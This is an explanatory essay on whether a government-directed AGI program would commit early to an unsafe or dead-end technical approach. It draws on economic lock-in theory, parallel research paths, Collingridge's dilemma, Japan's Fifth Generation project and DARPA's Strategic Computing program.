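# Would a state-directed AGI program lock in an unsafe or dead-end approach?

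## What lock-in means and why a program might commit early

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Private companies now do most of the work toward it, and each chooses its own methods. A government could take charge instead, and proposals for an American AGI program already exist. In a state-directed program, the government sets the goal, controls most of the money and has the final say over technical direction, whoever does the work. One objection is that such a program would commit early to one kind of system and then be hard to redirect, even if that system proved unsafe or didn't work.

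The objection combines three claims that can be true or false independently: that central direction leads to early commitment, that it makes any commitment, early or late, harder to leave, and that people will be unable to inspect and correct the chosen approach. A program could commit in its first month and lose nothing if it had picked well or could easily drop a bad choice, while one that deliberated for years could still end up with a machine nobody understands.

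A dead-end approach cannot reach its goal, however much the sponsor spends. An unsafe approach may reach its goal, which is why it is dangerous. For example, a system of hand-written rules might be easy to read but never achieve general intelligence, while a large neural network might achieve it without its developers being able to tell why it acts as it does.

### How a choice hardens

Lock-in occurs when leaving a chosen approach costs so much that people keep using it even when they know of a better one. Ordinary processes produce it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), starts from learning by use: people gain experience with a technology, engineers use that experience to improve it, and the better versions attract more users. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved quickly once designers could learn from real flights. A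 rival design that nobody flies misses these improvements, so a later comparison between the two partly reflects which one was used more.

Compatibility also contributes to lock-in. Once programs, spare parts and neighboring machines fit one design, a competing design has to imitate it or replace them all. Staff train in the established design, and much of their skill is useless elsewhere. Laboratories buy equipment that does only one job. Arthur's examples include the 1950s programming language FORTRAN and American color television. Engineers adopted both for sound reasons, but by the time conditions changed, users and the surrounding machinery had adapted to them, and better alternatives could not become established.

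Political promises lock in a design more through reputation than through engineering. A minister who has told a legislature that a particular machine will exist by a particular year loses face by dropping it, and the officials best placed to report that the design is failing may be the people who picked it. Contractors and regions that received money because of the promise also have reason to defend it. A company can face the same problem with its investors, but it will eventually run short of customers if it persists with a bad design, while a ministry can continue for as long as a legislature funds it.

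### Arthur's adoption model

Arthur turned increasing returns into a simple model. For example, suppose people arrive one at a time and choose between design A and design B. A is worth 10 to its next adopter, plus 0.5 for every earlier adopter of A. B is worth 8, plus 1.5 for every earlier adopter of B. The first person compares 10 with 8 and chooses A. The second compares 10.5 with 8 and also chooses A. B never gets its first user, so it never improves, and the gap widens with every arrival.

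Yet B was the better choice for a large group. With two earlier adopters each, the designs would tie at 11, and with three or more each, B would have the higher payoff. The last column below gives the total subsidy that would draw newcomers to B until it could attract them unaided, starting from a given number of A users.

| Earlier adopters | A pays the next person | B would pay with as many adopters | Subsidy needed to get B going |
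|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 23 | 20 |
| 100 | 60 | 158 | 927.5 |

A sponsor who backs B at the very start has to pay only the first newcomer 2 and the second 0.5, after which B spreads without further payments. Once a hundred people have taken A, the sponsor has to pay 35 newcomers in a row. Arthur therefore thought that a government with a clear favorite does best to tilt the process toward it at the outset, and that a small tax or subsidy introduced later achieves nothing.

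This result holds even when neither design is better than the other. Suppose that when neither design leads, half the adopters prefer A by 2 and half prefer B by 2, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to the value of the design they chose. Once A leads by more than four adopters, even someone who prefers B will take A, because the lead is worth more than the preference. A chance run of early adopters who prefer A can create that lead, and after that everyone takes A. Arthur showed that the lead wanders at random until, with probability one, it crosses one threshold or the other, and that even an observer who knows everyone's preferences cannot predict which design will win. Where adoption lowers a design's payoff, a large lead instead sends new adopters to the other design, so both survive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric dams, since each new dam leaves fewer good sites.

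This would be an argument for central direction if a planner could see the whole table. People in the crowd each take the best option at hand, and nobody has a reason to put up with B's weaker early years, whereas a planner who knew how both designs would improve would choose B on the first day. At the start of a real program, the planner sees something like the 10 and the 8, along with some experts' guesses about how fast each design will improve, and the right choice depends on those guesses. A government that goes by today's performance will make the crowd's mistake sooner and on everyone's behalf. Arthur himself allowed that a central authority could fund exploration of less popular paths, but he warned that the eventual returns may be hard to establish and that exploring large numbers of unknown paths has obvious costs.

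### The keyboard and its critics

The economic historian Paul David gave the theory its most famous case in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with the QWERTY layout. Rival makers soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, so there was no engineering reason to keep QWERTY. Some of these machines had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

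Touch typing then emerged in the late 1880s and used the Remington layout from the start. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout they would find in offices. Makers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so the makers adapted. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY. David attributed the outcome to technical interrelatedness (machine and typist have to match), economies of scale, and investments in skill that were hard to reverse.

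He also said the industry had standardized on the wrong system, citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s. In those experiments, retraining typists on a layout August Dvorak had patented in 1932 paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing records and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who supervised the Navy study, had an interest in its result. The encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout* describes a more careful test by Earle Strong for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Strong's typists needed 100 hours of training on the Dvorak layout just to regain their old speed, and then did no better than a matched group who spent the time practicing on QWERTY. Recent scholarship agrees with the critics.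 Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, call the layout's supposed inefficiency a misconception. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that QWERTY came about as close as anyone could expect, with the means available in 1873, to the best answer to a serious but temporary problem. That finding is consistent with half of David's story, that the layout outlasted the problem it was meant to solve, but nobody has shown that keeping it did much harm.

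Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) also criticize the model in *Path Dependence*. If someone owns design B, they can cut prices for the first buyers and recover the money later; with the numbers above, a giveaway worth 2.5 would capture the whole market. Large buyers can switch on their own, and buyers who expect many others to adopt can choose the design that will be better with many users. Liebowitz and Margolis's best example is videotape, where consumers left Sony's Beta format for VHS, which recorded for longer, even though Beta had a two-year head start. *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) describes a 2009 laboratory experiment in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none.

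In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the published version of his model, Arthur (1989) pointed out that foresight can make lock-in worse, since people may adopt whatever they expect to win. A few re-examined cases cannot establish that harmful lock-in is rare, but they do show that people who argued that it occurs chose poor examples, and that anyone who alleges it should have to prove it case by case.

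Liebowitz and Margolis sort the persistence of past choices into three degrees. In the first, an early choice endures and does no harm. In the second, the choice looked right at the time but later proved inferior and is now costly to change. In the third, people knew about a better, feasible option and failed to take it. They argue that only the third counts as a market failure. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether a market has failed, but it is too strict for judging an AGI program, because a government that made an honest, well-informed, but wrong choice in the program's second year and could not get out of it in the eighth would still be locked in.

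Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge a limit to their argument. Markets correct bad choices only when someone is free to profit from better ones. Where the state or the military controls the proceeds, the people who would gain from a change cannot make an enforceable deal with those in charge, and "suboptimal solutions might have considerable permanence." Liebowitz and Margolis offer this as reasoning, give no cases of state technology programs, and say that less is known outside markets. Still, the best-known skeptics of lock-in do not extend their skepticism to the setting in which a state-directed AGI program would operate.

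### Parallel paths

Planners have respectable reasons for choosing a design early. One design seems to cost less than three, and a budget office can price a complete specification more easily than a plan to try several approaches. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) recounts how economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, criticized Air Force research in the 1950s as excessively centralized. They objected to planners who tried to specify an entire weapon system before development had begun. They had found that first estimates of cost and performance were notoriously unreliable.

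Their alternative was parallel paths, in which the sponsor funds several approaches to one goal at the same time until evidence favors some of them. Richard Nelson, one of the RAND group, made the classic case for it in a 1961 article, and Scherer (2011) sets out Nelson's arithmetic in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which testing reveals whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one $100 million and 50 months.

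With a single prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. Building a second prototype in parallel lowers these to $88 million and 50.8 months, because it cuts the chance of being left with only a poor design from 60 percent to 36 percent. A third shortens the expected time to about 46 months but raises the expected cost to about $91 million. Three is the best number if each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million. According to Lenfle, other RAND work also found that the value of extra paths drops quickly after three or four.

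Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out an option. The Air Force could build one prototype, drop the design if it tested poorly, and start on another, up to three in all. That costs only $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. A patient sponsor might prefer it, but saves the money only if it will actually shut down a live project after 20 months and begin again. A locked-in program cannot make this kind of course correction, which means stopping, redirecting or replacing an approach when evidence turns against it. Switching is easier for the sponsor with parallel paths, because the replacement already exists and has people to speak up for it.

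Parallel efforts are not always worth the money. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, the memorandum that preceded the article, Nelson (1959) recommended them most clearly when the sponsor wants a large technical advance, it is very uncertain which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. AGI clearly meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to judge because it depends on whether small, cheap versions of an AI system reveal how the full-sized one will behave. If they do, the fighter example applies to AGI. If the important faults appear only at full size, each parallel effort will cost nearly as much as the program itself.

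Nelson's arithmetic also assumes that the designs succeed or fail independently, and the result depends heavily on this. If three approaches each have a 30 percent chance of reaching the goal and are independent, all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent, so at least one succeeds with probability 66 percent. Suppose instead that all three depend on the same premise, such as that one type of neural network will reach general intelligence given enough data and computing power, and that this premise has a 50 percent chance of being false. If it is true, each approach independently has a 60 percent chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each approach still has a 30 percent chance overall, and a progress report on any one of them would look the same as before. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or 47 percent.

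Adding teams that share the premise barely helps, because even a hundred of them can't raise the chance of success above 50 percent. Two independent approaches reach 51 percent. Diversity of approach therefore matters more than the number of teams, and a sponsor who counts contracts will overestimate how well the program has hedged.

This concern applies to private competition as well as to government. Under pluralism, independent developers or funders each choose their own approach, but they may all start from the same premise. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin observe that many of the possible strategies for attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge, so that solutions as well as problems are "in the air." Rivals who read the same papers may well choose the same approach. A state program could in principle do better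 by paying someone to pursue an approach that no company wants, though whether governments do this in practice is a historical question.

### Collingridge's dilemma

So far a wrong choice has wasted money and time. David Collingridge, who studied how societies can control technology, was concerned with harm. His 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* argues that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and that by the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) repeats his example of the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered the car's design and use, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution. The pollution is now obvious, but the car is hard to change because it is part of almost everything else. The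 table for designs A and B shows the same problem. Getting B going costs 2.5 at the start, when nobody knows how fast either design will improve, and 927.5 by the time a hundred users of A have found out how slowly A improves.

Collingridge thought better prediction was hopeless, and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly and cheaply and do little lasting damage. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the methods he recommended, including keeping several options open, managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched, and making experts less dogmatic. He preferred systems of many small units to a few very large ones with specialized, expensive infrastructure. A national AGI program built around one enormous computing site would be close to the opposite of his advice.

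Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and that Collingridge wants people to pay for this early, when they can least tell how much of it they need, since mistakes might be trivial or rare. When time is short, as in the race to the moon, Croy thinks it can be just as reasonable to accept less flexibility. Anyone who believes that a rival country is about to build AGI will find this persuasive. The argument is weaker where a mistake could be severe and hard to reverse, and Croy accepts that slower development and easier correction are justified when people can foresee such dangers. He proposes only that some of the approaches under development should always be easy to correct.

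Inspection also eases the dilemma, because people who can examine a system may find its faults while it is still easy to change. For AI, this depends as much on whether the program allows inspection as on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs.

These arguments yield four questions to ask of any large program, whether a government or a group of companies runs it:

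- When did it commit? The date matters less than what people knew by then, and how much they had already built around the choice.
- How many alternatives survived? Only approaches that could succeed if the favored one failed should count, which rules out extra teams working from the same premise.
- Who could object? An objection is worth most from people who understand the work, whose funding does not depend on the chosen approach, and whom the sponsor has to answer.
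- What inspection was possible? Outsiders need access to the work, and the technology has to be of a kind that makes sense to them once they have it.

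## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1993

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. It ran for eleven years, cost about 54 billion yen and produced working machines that almost nobody outside the project used. People often cite it as an example of a government backing the wrong kind of AI.

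The ministry's planners chose their method before the project began. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relays an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's research leaders. A committee from universities, industry and government laboratories met well over a hundred times between 1979 and the end of 1981 to settle the plan. Its members discussed several technologies, including scientific supercomputers, workstations and very large databases. They proposed a parallel computer, in which many processors share one problem, that would draw inferences from a store of knowledge. They also chose a logic programming language as the interface between hardware and software, so engineers would design processors to run that language and programmers would write in it.

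National pride partly explains the choice of logic programming. Other countries had accused Japan of copying American computers, and Carl Hewitt's *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) says the ministry behind the project wanted to prove them wrong and overtake IBM. Logic programming suited those aims because researchers had developed it mostly outside the United States.

The ministry kept another option open in computing generally, but not one that could serve as a substitute if logic turned out to be the wrong basis for AI. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* describes a separate eight-year project, also started in 1982, to build a conventional supercomputer for scientific arithmetic.

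### How logic programming works

In most languages, a programmer writes instructions for the computer to carry out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out how to answer questions from them. The best-known logic language is Prolog, whose first version dates from 1972. Here is a complete Prolog program:

```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yumi).
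grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

In the first two lines, Hana is a parent of Ken, and Ken is a parent of Yumi. The third line is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. Words that start with a capital letter stand for unknowns. A user can then ask `grandparent(hana, Who)`, which means "whose grandparent is Hana?"

1. Prolog finds the grandparent rule and puts Hana in place of X. It now has to establish two things: `parent(hana, Y)` and `parent(Y, Who)`.
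2. The first line of the program matches `parent(hana, Y)` if Y is Ken.
3. That leaves `parent(ken, Who)`. The first line doesn't fit, because it is about Hana's child, but the second fits if Who is Yumi.

Nothing is left to prove, so the answer is Yumi. Anyone can check the three steps against the three lines. The same program returns Hana for the reverse question, `grandparent(Who, yumi)`.

Prolog also searches without the programmer specifying how. Suppose Hana has another child, Mari, who has no children and whose line in the program comes before Ken's. Prolog tries Mari first, finds no children, then goes back and tries Ken. Programmers call this backtracking.

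Each of the three numbered steps is roughly one logical inference, and the Japanese planners stated their goals in logical inferences per second. They wanted a prototype with about a thousand processors that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second. Prolog systems of the time managed 40,000 at best, according to David H. D. Warren in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. Even the lower target was 2,500 times that speed. Warren had written the first Prolog compiler and was one of the foreign specialists who assessed the project in 1992.

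### From Prolog to KL1

A new research center, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), did the central work under its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi. It started with 40 researchers on loan from industry. The ministry paid for all the research, in the stages below. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million.

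| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget, billion yen (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | Basic technologies | 8 |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | Small and medium subsystems | 22 |
| Final | 1989–1991 | Complete prototype | 21 |
| Added year | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 |

ICOT's first machines, called personal sequential inference machines (PSI), were workstations that ran an extended form of Prolog one step at a time. The researchers wrote the whole operating system in the same language.

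The next step was to make many processors work together. The operating system of a parallel machine has to manage several processes that run at once and exchange messages, and Prolog could not describe these. Furukawa called this lack of concurrency a serious problem. Backtracking made concurrency hard to add, because if one processor sends the others the guess that Y is Mari and later withdraws it, they all have to undo any work based on it.

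In 1983 Ehud Shapiro from Israel and Keith Clark and Steve Gregory from London visited ICOT. They had already designed a remedy, logic languages that replaced backtracking with "committed choice". Each rule starts with a test called a guard, and the computer takes the first rule whose guard succeeds and permanently discards the others. In the family example, a program that had committed to Mari would fail even though Ken would have led to an answer, so programmers who want a search have to write it themselves.

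ICOT's Kazunori Ueda then designed a simpler language of this type, Guarded Horn Clauses, and ICOT made it the core of its own language, KL1. This let the project split its remaining work between teams building parallel hardware for KL1 and teams writing software in it.

By 1992 ICOT had several parallel inference machines running and an operating system for them, PIMOS. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* puts the total at about 1,000 processors, apparently spread over those machines. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, puts the hardware's speed at 100 million inferences per second, and Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, put it at 150 million. By either figure, the project reached the bottom of its target range but not the top. Warren thought this remarkable, though he noted that an inference in KL1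 does somewhat less than one in Prolog.

### Corrections within logic programming

The move to KL1 shows that ICOT could change course. It planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, so that it could use the results, and within about three years it had replaced the language it had planned to build everything on. Yet Warren complained that a schedule with fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliveries seemed to have ruled out the changes of direction that basic research needs. Both accounts can be right, because ICOT was willing to reconsider which kind of logic programming to use but never seriously reconsidered whether to use logic programming at all.

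The switch from Prolog to KL1 weakened the case for logic. The planners had wanted a language in which a program reads as a statement of what is true. Warren argued that a KL1 program at best described a procedure for solving a problem, which left no particular reason to keep the connection with logic. He also thought the language too crude for most users, yet too elaborate to be the lowest layer of the system. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that by leaving Prolog the project lost an essential part of the language's elegance and usefulness, and arguably some of its own impact.

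Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, defended ICOT's choice. He wrote that, when ICOT made it, no other logic language that ran efficiently on many processors could express an operating system. By 1992 he agreed with Warren that newer languages, which combined Prolog's search with concurrency, would be a better starting point. But by then ICOT had machines, an operating system and applications that all depended on KL1.

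Few of the project's reviewers had much reason to question its foundation. ICOT invited foreign specialists to a closed evaluation workshop in June 1992. Fuchi himself chaired it, and the ten invited speakers included Warren, Clark and Shapiro, according to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992). Clark declared a vested interest. Shapiro's *Report* (1992) described a "Logic Programming Mafia" whose members stood up one after another to praise the project and urge two ministry officials to extend ICOT's life. These reviewers could be blunt about engineering, but it would have been odd for them to conclude that logic programming was a mistake.

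The computer manufacturers were better placed to object, since they had lent ICOT its staff, sat on its technical committee, and had ordinary customers to satisfy. Feigenbaum and Shrobe report that the manufacturers became disenchanted because ICOT had committed itself to a language outside the mainstream and had not produced a stream of applications that customers found useful. But the ministry was funding the project, so it did not depend on the manufacturers' enthusiasm.

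### Overtaken hardware

The special hardware aged worst of any part of the design. Warren wrote that by 1992 ordinary commercial processors ran Prolog at least as well as the PSI machines. Clark pointed out that good compilers gave comparable speed on $5,000 workstations, which also ran Unix and its familiar tools. He recalled that special machines for Lisp, the older American AI language, had failed for the same reason. Stevens concluded in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* that the project had shown that special-purpose hardware gives knowledge-based systems no speed advantage.

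Arthur's learning by use worked against the state's choice here. Commercial chips had millions of buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement, while ICOT's processors had one sponsor and at most a few hundred users. A faster inference machine could lead for a year or two, but its designers then had to match the progress of an entire industry.

ICOT's software was also tied to its hardware. ICOT gave its programs away, but Gallaire noted in *Report on FGCS Project* that people lacked the machines to run them. The existing Unix version of KL1 was too slow and limited for large programs. The ministry therefore paid for a two-year follow-on project, starting in April 1993, whose main task was to move KL1 and PIMOS to ordinary Unix computers, reversing the 1981 decision to design language and hardware for each other. The researchers planned to make the new version as machine-independent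 as possible and ten times faster than the old one on a single processor.

Some of the software was never ported, and the *FGCS Digital Archive* still offers programs that no current machine can run. The ideas have lasted better. Shapiro, for example, is still developing concurrent logic programming, and his *GLP* (2026) presents a new language of this kind for AI.

### Was it a failure?

Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* repeats the usual verdict that the project was a "disastrous failure" that squandered $400 million. The project did fail to launch a new computer industry. ICOT's applications, including legal reasoning, chip design and genetic analysis, remained demonstrations. Stevens thought the world probably would not adopt such systems as a major alternative to conventional programming.

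The project did better as research. Stevens complained that outsiders had judged it as both basic research and product development without deciding which it was, and argued that a negative result in basic research is not a failure. Tick, who had worked at ICOT for a year, thought its subtler success lay in training people (*ICOT Evaluation Report*, 1992). Engineers from rival companies worked side by side and published in international journals, and an unusual number earned doctorates. Foreign governments took the project seriously enough to imitate it. Clark believed that without it, Britain's Alvey program and the European Community's ESPRIT program would have been much smaller or never have started. The United States responded with its own AI program.

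Whether logic programming was a dead end depends on the goal. It reached the project's speed target, but that target, set in inferences per second, measured only how fast a machine does logic, not whether fast logic produces intelligence. The planners had assumed that it would. Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired ICOT's main committee, had predicted that the machines' intelligence would be "greatly improved to match that of a human being". Nothing ICOT built came close, and neither has any later system made only of hand-written facts and rules. If a program's milestones measure only how well its chosen method runs, the program can meet them all without finding out that the method falls short of the goal.

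### Treleaven's defense

Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist who had worked briefly at ICOT and advised several governments on research, disputed the usual criticism that the ministry should not have relied on logic alone. In his 1992 evaluation, *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he wrote that the planners had no alternative when they made their decision, since neural networks "were a good seven years away." A neural network learns from examples by adjusting large numbers of numerical connections, so nobody has to write its rules.

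There were alternatives to Prolog, and three American companies were already selling Lisp machines. But a Lisp project would also have relied on experts to write down what they knew in symbols, so it would have offered little protection if that approach failed. Treleaven is probably right that the planners of 1981 had few other approaches to choose from. Gallaire, who had directed a similar European laboratory, also thought logic was the right choice for studying knowledge-based systems, though he suggested that ICOT should have done more to connect it with other methods.

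Treleaven's defense justifies the original decision much better than it justifies the years that followed. In 1989, seven years into the project, the final stage was just beginning and the ministry still had almost 25 billion yen to spend, about 45 percent of the total. If neural networks had become a real option by then, some of that could have gone to them, but the ministry spent the money on completing the prototype. Funding neural networks would have given the ministry a second approach to compare with the first, when it knew far more than it had in 1981. It would not have rescued the original goal, because neural networks had their great successes more than twenty years later.

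The ministry changed its mind about logic in a successor program, Real World Computing. Treleaven wrote that if every mention of logic in the Fifth Generation plan were replaced with neural networks, the two programs' plans would be almost identical. He meant this as praise for the original plan, but it might also suggest that the ministry had come to distrust logic and was still willing to commit to an approach early.

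### What the successor did differently

That reading is a little unfair to Real World Computing, which MITI launched in 1992 and funded for ten years. *Toward Flexible Intelligence* (Otsu, 1993) describes its aim as "human-like flexible information processing", a much looser goal than a number of inferences per second. Kahaner (1992) summarizes a draft plan in which neural networks were prominent, but the ministry expected future systems to combine them with massively parallel computing, optical computing and logic programming.

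ICOT had concentrated the Fifth Generation's core research in a single institute. Computerworld's *Japan RWC project offers glimpses into IT future* counts 54 laboratories in the successor project, from 16 Japanese companies, four foreign companies and one government institution. Its researchers also used ordinary hardware, a sensible change after ICOT's experience with custom processors. They linked 32 personal computers into a system that, according to HPCwire, had the power of a low-end supercomputer at 20 to 40 percent of the cost.

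Covering more topics is not by itself the same as pursuing Nelson's parallel paths, which all aim at one requirement. The goal of flexible information processing was so vague that it is hard to say what result would have counted against any of the approaches. Stevens wondered whether the new program was also a retreat from risk. The bet in the Fifth Generation plan was at least clear enough for people to see how it turned out.

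The paradigm changed when the old project was due to end anyway. MITI had to negotiate the budget with the Ministry of Finance every year, so in principle the government could have stopped or redirected the work much earlier. In practice, the planned ten-year term limited the commitment more than any review did. The extension and the follow-on project added three years, but the follow-on was meant to spread results, not to build another generation of inference machines.

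### What people could inspect

Outsiders could see much of the Fifth Generation project. ICOT held international conferences, hosted foreign researchers for long stays and published its results. Its claims were harder to test independently. Clark wrote that ICOT had not properly documented KL1 or the structure of its applications, and both he and Warren asked for comparisons with the best conventional machines and methods, which ICOT had not yet made. Without those comparisons, a visitor could confirm that a program ran faster on many processors than on one, but not that the overall approach was worth the effort.

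The technology was unusually easy to read, at least in small pieces. In the family example, a person can follow every step from question to answer. KL1 programs were harder to follow because a reader had to track how processes interacted over time. Still, programmers had written every rule and could look up the one responsible for any particular step.

The best evidence on large collections of rules, however, comes from XCON, an American system with no connection to ICOT. Digital Equipment Corporation used it to turn customers' orders for VAX computers into complete specifications. XCON was written as if-then rules, not in Prolog. It started from the facts of an order and added conclusions until the design was finished. It was a commercial success. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy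 and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or around 60 changes a week. The system still performed well, but engineers found it increasingly hard to modify, and Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, for writing its successor.

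Editing the rules is difficult because they affect one another. Two simplified rules of the same type might be "if the order has a disk drive but no controller, add a controller" and "if the cabinet has no free slots, add a second cabinet." A new controller may fill the last slot and trigger the second rule, so an engineer who edits the first rule can also change when the system adds cabinets. With 6,200 rules, about 19 million pairs might interact in this way, as might longer chains, so nobody can foresee all the effects by reading the rules one at a time.

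An engineer with a faulty XCON order could list the rules that had produced it and read each one in something close to English. Neural networks can't be inspected this way, because their behavior comes from numbers set by training rather than written by programmers. The logic-based approach was therefore easier to inspect than the neural networks that later overtook it, even though it fell short of human-level intelligence. A government that had chosen between the two only on ease of inspection would have stayed with logic.

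## The US Strategic Computing program, 1983–1993

Alarm over Japan's project helped persuade Congress to fund an American program to build intelligent machines. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon agency that pays universities and companies to do high-risk research, ran the program, called Strategic Computing, and spent $1 billion on it over ten years. The program did not produce an intelligent machine, but DARPA changed course more than the Japanese ministry, which only replaced one kind of logic programming with another. DARPA canceled its showcase project, cut the AI methods it had started with, began funding neural networks and eventually shifted its goal from intelligent machines to fast computers.

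### The pyramid

*Strategic Computing*, the plan DARPA issued in October 1983, presents the program as a pyramid in which each layer depends on the ones beneath it.

| Layer, from the top | Contents |
|---|---|
| Goal | A broad base of machine intelligence technology |
| Military applications | Autonomous vehicles, a "pilot's associate" for the cockpit, battle management for the navy |
| AI software | Vision, speech, natural language, expert systems |
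| Computer architectures | Parallel machines for signals, symbols and general use |
| Microelectronics | Faster silicon and gallium arsenide chips |
| Infrastructure | Networks, research computers, chip-making services |

An expert system is a program like XCON, with rules that programmers have collected from human specialists.

The land vehicle shows how much the program's layers depended on one another. DARPA wanted a scout that could cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, find its own way and report what it saw. Its vision software would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, from computers small enough to fit in about 15 cubic feet. Computers of the time could execute 30 to 40 million. The vehicle therefore could not meet its goal unless other contractors delivered a compact parallel computer at least 250 times as fast, and they needed better chips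 to build it.

All three applications relied on expert systems, so if expert systems disappointed, all three would suffer at once. They looked like separate bets because the vehicle relied mainly on vision, the pilot's associate on speech and battle management on natural language.

### Kahn against Cooper

In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) trace much of the program's later trouble to a disagreement that its two founders never settled. One of them, Robert Kahn, directed DARPA's computing office and had helped design the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. He thought that chips, parallel machines and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He wanted to fund good researchers and follow whatever worked, and he refused to predict the results. He liked to compare research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, which would have been unnecessary if the explorers had known what they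 would find.

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, agreed about the technology but not about how to pay for it. He did not believe Congress would give hundreds of millions of dollars to a "technology base", so he wanted specific machines for the armed forces, with dates and measurable milestones. When Kahn went into the hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined the agency, rewrite the plan around the applications. Kahn had expected progress to start with the chips and move up the pyramid, but in the rewritten plan the applications "pull" the technology from above.

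Cooper was probably right about Congress, and without his promises the program might not have existed. But the promised applications started at the same time as the research they depended on, so their builders had to either leave room for inventions that might never arrive or use equipment already on sale. The deadlines were also deliberately optimistic. Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle project, asked vision researchers what they could realistically achieve and "sort of added twenty percent". When they objected, he settled for a schedule he considered too easy, though the researchers thought it was too hard.

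### Two vehicles

In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract for the Autonomous Land Vehicle, worth $10.6 million over 42 months. Later that year DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one it had originally planned. Martin bought most of the parts off the shelf and built a boxy, eight-wheeled vehicle ten feet high with a video camera at the front.

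For the first test, the vehicle had to follow a kilometer of fairly straight, paved road. The software found the edges of the road in the camera image and plotted a course down the middle. Another program compared that course with the vehicle's actual position and corrected the steering. The vehicle passed, covering 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace.

Roads then turned out to be much harder to detect than expected. Trucks tracked dirt onto the asphalt and blurred its edges. In the fall, the low sun glittered on pebbles in the surface. Shadows and repair patches also caused errors. The first road-following program had worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. Its replacement, "flat earth", ran quickly but assumed level ground. The next, "hill-and-dale", could handle slopes but not curves, and a fourth that could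 handle curves ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

Martin always had another public demonstration a few months away, so it stuck to methods it could trust. The vehicle was also supposed to be a test bed for university vision researchers, but they could rarely use it because Martin's staff were busy preparing demonstrations and its computers did not run Unix, the operating system the academics wrote their software for. One supplier could not test its obstacle-avoidance program in a parking lot because the program worked only on roads.

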